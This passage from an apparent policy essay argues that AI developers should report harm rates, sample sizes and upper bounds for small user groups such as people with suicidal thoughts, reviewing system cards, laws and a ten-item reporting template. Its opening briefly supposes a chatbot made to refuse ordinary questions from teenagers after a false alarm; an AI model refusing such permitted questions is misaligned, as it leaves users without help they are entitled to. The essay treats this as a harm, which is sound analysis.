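However, acting on an alarm too soon can do harm. Lum and colleagues warn that retraining a model to remove an exaggerated disparity is likely to make it less useful for every group. A chatbot developer might respond to a false alarm by refusing ordinary questions from teenagers. Checking an alarm also takes a lot of data if no classifier can find the group, since getting 300 conversations from a group that makes up 0.1% of conversations would require about 300,000 random ones. Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously if most are false. If one group in 100 is failing, and each test has 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm,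 only about 14% of alarms are real.

These objections are good reasons to confirm a sign of harm before changing the model, but weak reasons not to check each group. When a developer claims that a group is safe, the error to guard against is missing a real harm, so the developer should have to prove that the group is safe.

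## What developers report now and what they should report

A developer who has to prove that a model is safe for a group must publish enough for readers to check the proof. Readers need at least the number of conversations from the group, the number that were harmful, and how the developer found them. Recent system cards give some of this information for some groups, but seldom all of it for any one group.

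### What recent disclosures contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has separate scores for suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and child safety, most with a margin of error. In one test, another Claude model played users in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of these conversations (± 14 points) without a system prompt, the instructions that a product gives its model, and in 94% (± 7 points) with the system prompt from Anthropic's own app. A company that builds on the model without adding safeguards should expect a rate closer to 60%.

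The card does not give the number of conversations in this test, but the margins allow a rough estimate. Anthropic reports that its election test had 300 harmful prompts, and one failure in 300 produces almost exactly the published margin if that margin is a 95% interval. By the same formula, the suicide test had about 50 conversations, so 94% means about three failures. The older Fable 5 scored 100% in the app, and the card gives no margin for that score. The usual formula returns a margin of zero when there are no failures, which may be why perfect scores appear without one. Perfect scores need a bound as much as any other score, and no failures in 50 conversations would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate.

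The names of the tests can also mislead. The child safety tests mostly check whether the model refuses to help people exploit children. Anthropic's app is for adults only, and the child safety section has no score for how the model treats a child who reaches it through another company's product. The mental health section has no score for mania or psychosis. Scores for single messages combine seven languages, which do not include Swahili or Zulu. With the app's instructions, 0.47% of responses to harmful requests were unacceptable, so if the languages have equal weight, the rate in any one of them could be as high as 3.3%.

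OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports two kinds of safety score, and neither is a harm rate for a group. One kind comes from hard cases, as in the company's August card, and the card gives no counts or intervals for it. In simulated conversations about mental health, for example, 99.1% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, complied with OpenAI's policy. If each conversation had ten replies, the share of conversations with at least one reply that broke the policy could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9%.

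The other kind comes from real traffic. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that the new model would give disallowed responses about mental health in 0.02% of all turns, down from 0.03%. This is a much better basis for a claim about real use than a set of hard cases, but the rate is a share of all turns, not just those in which a user needed help. In October 2025, OpenAI had estimated that at most 0.09% of messages showed signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance. If all the forecast failures were replies to such messages, the model would fail on more than a fifth of them. The true share could be far lower, because the categories may not match and OpenAI warns that its labels can be imprecise for rare behaviour. The card doesn't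 give the number of turns in which a user needed help, so readers can't work out the true share.

OpenAI tested the forecast changes at a 10% significance level, with no correction for the number of categories. That suits screening for worse results but is too lenient for claiming an improvement, such as the fall in mental health failures.

Both companies' cards are more careful elsewhere. The July card notes that an apparent decline in one test of monitoring rests on only two to five positive cases per data point, and describes it as highly uncertain. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra includes the confidence intervals mentioned earlier and says that finding no attacks in one test of the model's own conduct does not establish good behaviour in other settings. It also says that its tests for users under 18 do not estimate how often failures occur in typical use. Readers would benefit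 from the same intervals and warnings beside every score for users in crisis.

Relative changes are the least informative figures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also cites the 65% fall in undesired responses. That fall could have taken the harm rate from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%, and only the second result would be low enough for the service in the running example.

Kaur reviewed nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, from the GPT-4 technical report to the system card for Claude Opus 4. Only one result in the nine gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. Kaur doesn't identify it, but the Claude 2 card's report of four failures in 328 prompts fits. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials were correlated, so even that result's effective sample size is unknown. Kaur calls the review preliminary,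 and it predates the cards described above. Anthropic's election test shows some progress, since readers can now work out that the model failed on one prompt in 300. Outside the largest companies, the audit of the Ash chatbot went much further and published the count at every step.

### What rules and guidance ask for

NIST's voluntary guidance includes a draft, AI 800-2, on how to plan, run and report automated benchmark tests, including how to express uncertainty. In the companion document, AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues warn that some common ways of computing benchmark results give invalid uncertainty estimates. Both documents are about test questions, but a developer could apply their central distinction to a group of users by saying whether a score describes 50 scripted conversations or all the conversations such users might have.

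The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories agree to run evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and to send the EU's AI Office a report with the results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help an official understand what a test looked like, but they provide almost no information about a rare failure. The risks listed for every signatory are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code has no provision for reporting a harm rate in each group of users.

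California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is binding and has a similar focus. It defines a catastrophic risk by what one incident could do, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A chatbot that contributed to a hundred separate suicides would not meet that definition. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both this law and the EU code. A company can satisfy both without measuring harm to small groups.

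Another California law, SB 243, does concern such a group. It applies to companion chatbots, which sustain a relationship with the user. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, along with their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The law requires the count of referrals without any denominator, and it limits the report to the listed information. Two operators could therefore each report 10,000 referrals, all of them warranted, even if one missed about 5% of the 10,500 conversations that called for a referral and the other missed 90% of 100,000.

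New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring results by group. It covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, and its rules require a yearly independent audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each ethnic or racial category, and each combination of the two. The published summary gives each category's number of applicants, selection rate and *impact ratio*, which is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate in any category. The rules do not require confidence intervals.

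They do let the auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify this and still publish the category's size and selection rate. A minimum size makes sense, because ratios based on a few people are mostly noise, but it shouldn't be a percentage. Among 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,900 people, whose selection rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Among 500 applicants, a category of 15 people would have to stay in, with a margin of about 25 points. A similar rule for chatbots would exempt the group in the running example however much data the service collected.

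### Ten items for a report on one group

Kaur offers the most complete template so far for reporting a test that found no harm. A developer fills in its 22 fields once for each model and category of harm, but none of the fields is for a group of users. *Fairness Cards*, a template proposed in *Position* (2026), requires results by group, which older model cards only recommend, but it covers fairness in general rather than rare harms. A report on a small group needs parts of both templates, and ten items cover what a reader has to know.

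Developers should first report the group and how they decided who belongs to it. "Users in crisis" could mean people who said they were in crisis, people whom a classifier flagged, or people whom a clinician confirmed, and each definition gives a different harm rate. Developers should then state whether the rate is per message, per conversation or per user, an item taken from Kaur's template, because a rate per message can't be converted into either of the others.

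Kaur also asks for the exact numbers of trials and harms, counted in the same unit. A score of 98% could mean 49 good conversations out of 50, with an upper bound of 9.1% on the failure rate, or 4,900 out of 5,000, with an upper bound of 2.4%. Developers should also report the effective sample size and the correlation used to calculate it, since 50 conversations with one simulated user may provide little more information than a single conversation.

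Kaur wants developers to report two upper bounds, the exact bound on the raw counts and a second one that allows for correlation. These matter most after a perfect score. Kaur points out that a developer already has everything it needs to calculate the bound, so it can publish it without collecting more data. A developer who compares the group with other users, or a new model with an old one, should also report the smallest difference that the study could reliably detect. Kaur requires the developer to set this difference before the study, so that it can't pick whatever difference the finished study happened to be able to detect.

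Kaur's template has no field for the error rates of the classifiers that identify the group's members and score the harm. A report on a group needs these rates, because if a classifier misses a tenth of the group, all of those missed users could have been harmed. The report also needs a list of every group the developer examined, with the date each was chosen, because one clean result is much weaker evidence if it is the best of 50.

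The ninth item is the source of the conversations. Readers need to know whether they came from real traffic, hard cases or simulated users, and which version of the product was running. The two scores for Fable 5.1, 60% and 94%, show how much the version can matter. Kaur asks for something more ambitious, a measure of how much the test differs from each kind of real use.

The last item is a list of groups for which the developer makes no claim. Kaur's template ends with a similar admission for harms, a declaration that a certain harm is too rare for any affordable test to rule out. For groups, the reason may be too little data, no way to find the members, or no definition of the harm. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, describe a group of the last kind, children who mention to a chatbot that somebody is hurting them. They examined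 17 sets of safety categories, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Of the 144 categories with definitions clear enough to classify, 104 describe what a model says, 25 describe what a user intends and 15 describe the user's situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child who discloses harm by another person. (Another 30 categories were too vague to classify.)

Egal and Taskin also wrote five messages of this kind and sent each to six chatbots. In one, a child asks for help with homework and mentions an injury in passing. None of the 30 replies asked the open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. Five invented messages can't be used to estimate a harm rate, but a developer that uses only the existing categories couldn't estimate one either. Without the tenth item, readers would probably assume that a developer that reported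 nothing about these children had found no problem.

### The form filled in

Suppose the group in the running example is users who express suicidal thoughts. The service runs its classifier on the sample of 100,000 conversations, and two clinicians read the 190 it flags. They confirm that 90 come from the group and judge all 90 harmless.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Group and membership | Users who express suicidal thoughts, openly or by hint; flagged by a classifier, then confirmed by two clinicians |
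| Unit | Conversation, at most one per user; harmful if either clinician finds a reply that encourages suicide or ignores a sign of it |
| Trials and harms | 90 conversations, 0 harmful |
| Effective sample size | 90, because no user appears twice |
| Upper bound | 3.3% for conversations that the classifier can find; 12.9% for the whole group in the worst case |
| Smallest detectable difference | 3.2 percentage points above the 0.1% rate among other users, with 80% power |
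| Error rates | Classifier: sensitivity 90%, specificity 99.9%; clinicians: not measured |
| Groups examined | This one only, named before sampling |
| Source | Random sample of one week's text conversations, from users who allow research on their data; current model with all safeguards |
| No claim | Conversations that the classifier misses; minors and speakers of each language as separate groups; users who do not allow research |

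The worst case in the fifth row assumes that every conversation the classifier missed was harmful. On Kaur's scale of permissible claims, 90 clean trials support only the weakest claim, an upper bound. It takes 138 clean trials just to halve the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%.

From this form, the service could publish the following:

> In 90 randomly sampled conversations in which our classifier detected suicidal thoughts, clinicians found no harmful replies. At 95% confidence, fewer than 3.3% of such conversations contain one. This does not show that we meet our limit of 1%, and we make no claim about the roughly one in ten conversations involving suicidal thoughts that our classifier misses.

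The service could not publish "Our model is safe for people with suicidal thoughts". It also should not write "We reviewed 100,000 conversations and found no harm to anyone expressing suicidal thoughts". Even if that sentence is accurate, it could lead readers to divide zero by 100,000, when the evidence comes from 90 conversations. If the service had found no harm in 299 such conversations instead of 90, it could lower the figure in its statement to 1%, but it would still have to include the warning about the conversations that its classifier misses.

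### Objections to publishing this much

A developer can't count users with suicidal thoughts without inferring something very sensitive about them, so privacy is a serious concern. The count requires labels on a sample of conversations, not a permanent mark on anyone's account, and the service can delete the labels once it has the totals. OpenAI already makes such estimates. Restricting the sample to users who agree to research, as OpenAI does in its forecasts, protects people who object, but it may bias the count if they differ from those who agree. The form therefore lists people who object under "no claim".

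Publishing a count for a very small group can identify someone. If a school's chatbot has 12 pupils in a group and the report says that one was harmed, classmates may guess who it was. The developer should withhold the count in such cases. Readers lose little, because even 12 clean results would give an upper bound of 22% on the rate of harm. The developer has to set the minimum group size for reporting beforehand and apply it to good and bad results alike, or it could use privacy as an excuse to hide failures. The danger is much smaller on a large service. Out of ten million conversations a day, about 10,000 come from the group, and nobody could recognise a person from a total of 90.

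A large company can afford the labelling. With the 99% screen described earlier, finding 299 members takes about 110 hours of reading. If two clinicians read everything at an assumed $100 an hour each, the cost is $22,000 per group, or $220,000 per release for ten groups. Companies would have to repeat the work often. Anthropic, for example, followed Fable 5.1 with a new version after ten weeks (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For comparison, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips just to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A small developer may not be able to afford the labelling, but it can still fill in the form with the data it has and write "no claim" for the rest.

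A published limit also tempts developers to game it. A model with a 1% harm rate has a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 conversations, but a 23% chance if the developer secretly runs the test five times and publishes the best result. A developer could also define the group narrowly to exclude the difficult cases. Kaur recommends that developers publicly register the harms, sampling plan and decision rule before the test, and that independent bodies keep some test material secret. The infrastructure for this is still missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published test results, includes plans to link to a system for registering evaluations in advance and another for audit records, once these are implemented. Publishing the bound itself, rather than a pass or a fail, also weakens the temptation, because getting from 1.1% to 0.9% no longer turns a fail into a pass.

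Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. A lawyer could quote the 3.3% upper bound in court as though the company had admitted to harming one user in thirty, and SB 243 lets injured users sue operators who violate it. A company that never measures the rate has no such figure to disclose. Every developer therefore has a reason to leave the form blank, and the most honest ones would suffer most if they alone filled it in. This is a reason to require the form rather than abandon it. If every company had to publish the same table, an upper bound would look like the ordinary statistic it is. Legislators could also bar courts from treating the bound alone as proof of harm.

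Finally, a table of exact-looking figures can suggest more knowledge than the developer has. The 3.3% covers only chance variation, and it would be wrong if the clinicians had overlooked harm. The worst-case figure of 12.9% therefore belongs in the same row, and the form includes a note that nobody measured the clinicians' errors. Kaur's longer template is more open to this objection because it has fields for a test's success rate against acceptable models, which Kaur concedes is hard to estimate, and for the prior odds that the model is bad. Experts can use those fields to weigh a red-teaming campaign, but in a public statement about one group, the fields would mostly add numbers that readers can't check.

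### Voluntary reports, outside audits and legal duties

Voluntary reporting has produced nearly everything the public knows about these harm rates, including OpenAI's estimates of users in distress and the audit of Ash. It lets developers try new methods quickly, but they can also change methods whenever they like, which makes it hard to hold them to earlier figures. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but later changed its method so much that it considered a fair comparison with real use infeasible. Anthropic notes under most of its tables that older models' scores differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated the tests. Both companies deserve credit for disclosing these changes, but readers have no consistent series that would show whether a group has become safer over two years.

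An outside auditor with access to the conversations under a confidentiality agreement could relabel a sample, measure the classifier's sensitivity, and look for harm among the conversations it left unflagged. This would partly answer the privacy objection, because the developer wouldn't have to publish the conversations. Current practice falls well short of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reports on third-party audits vary widely in content and style, and that their quality has declined according to some analyses. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and say little about their methods. Readers who can't inspect an audit have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and the developer usually chooses the auditor and decides what to release.

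Of the three, only a legal duty reaches companies with something to hide, and it removes the penalty for disclosing first. But if the law requires a badly chosen number, companies can end up managing that number. Under SB 243, for example, an operator can increase its count of referrals by showing a hotline to everyone who mentions a bad day. A law that set one pass mark for all groups would have similar problems, because the smallest groups could never supply enough data to pass, and developers would have a reason not to look for them.

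It would be better to require developers to fill in the form, including the row for groups without a claim, and to let an auditor check the entries against the underlying conversations. Regulators could still set ceilings for a few severe harms in groups large enough to measure. California could start with a small amendment to SB 243 requiring operators to report, alongside the number of referrals, an estimate of how many conversations called for a referral, how many of those received one, and the size of the labelled sample behind both figures.
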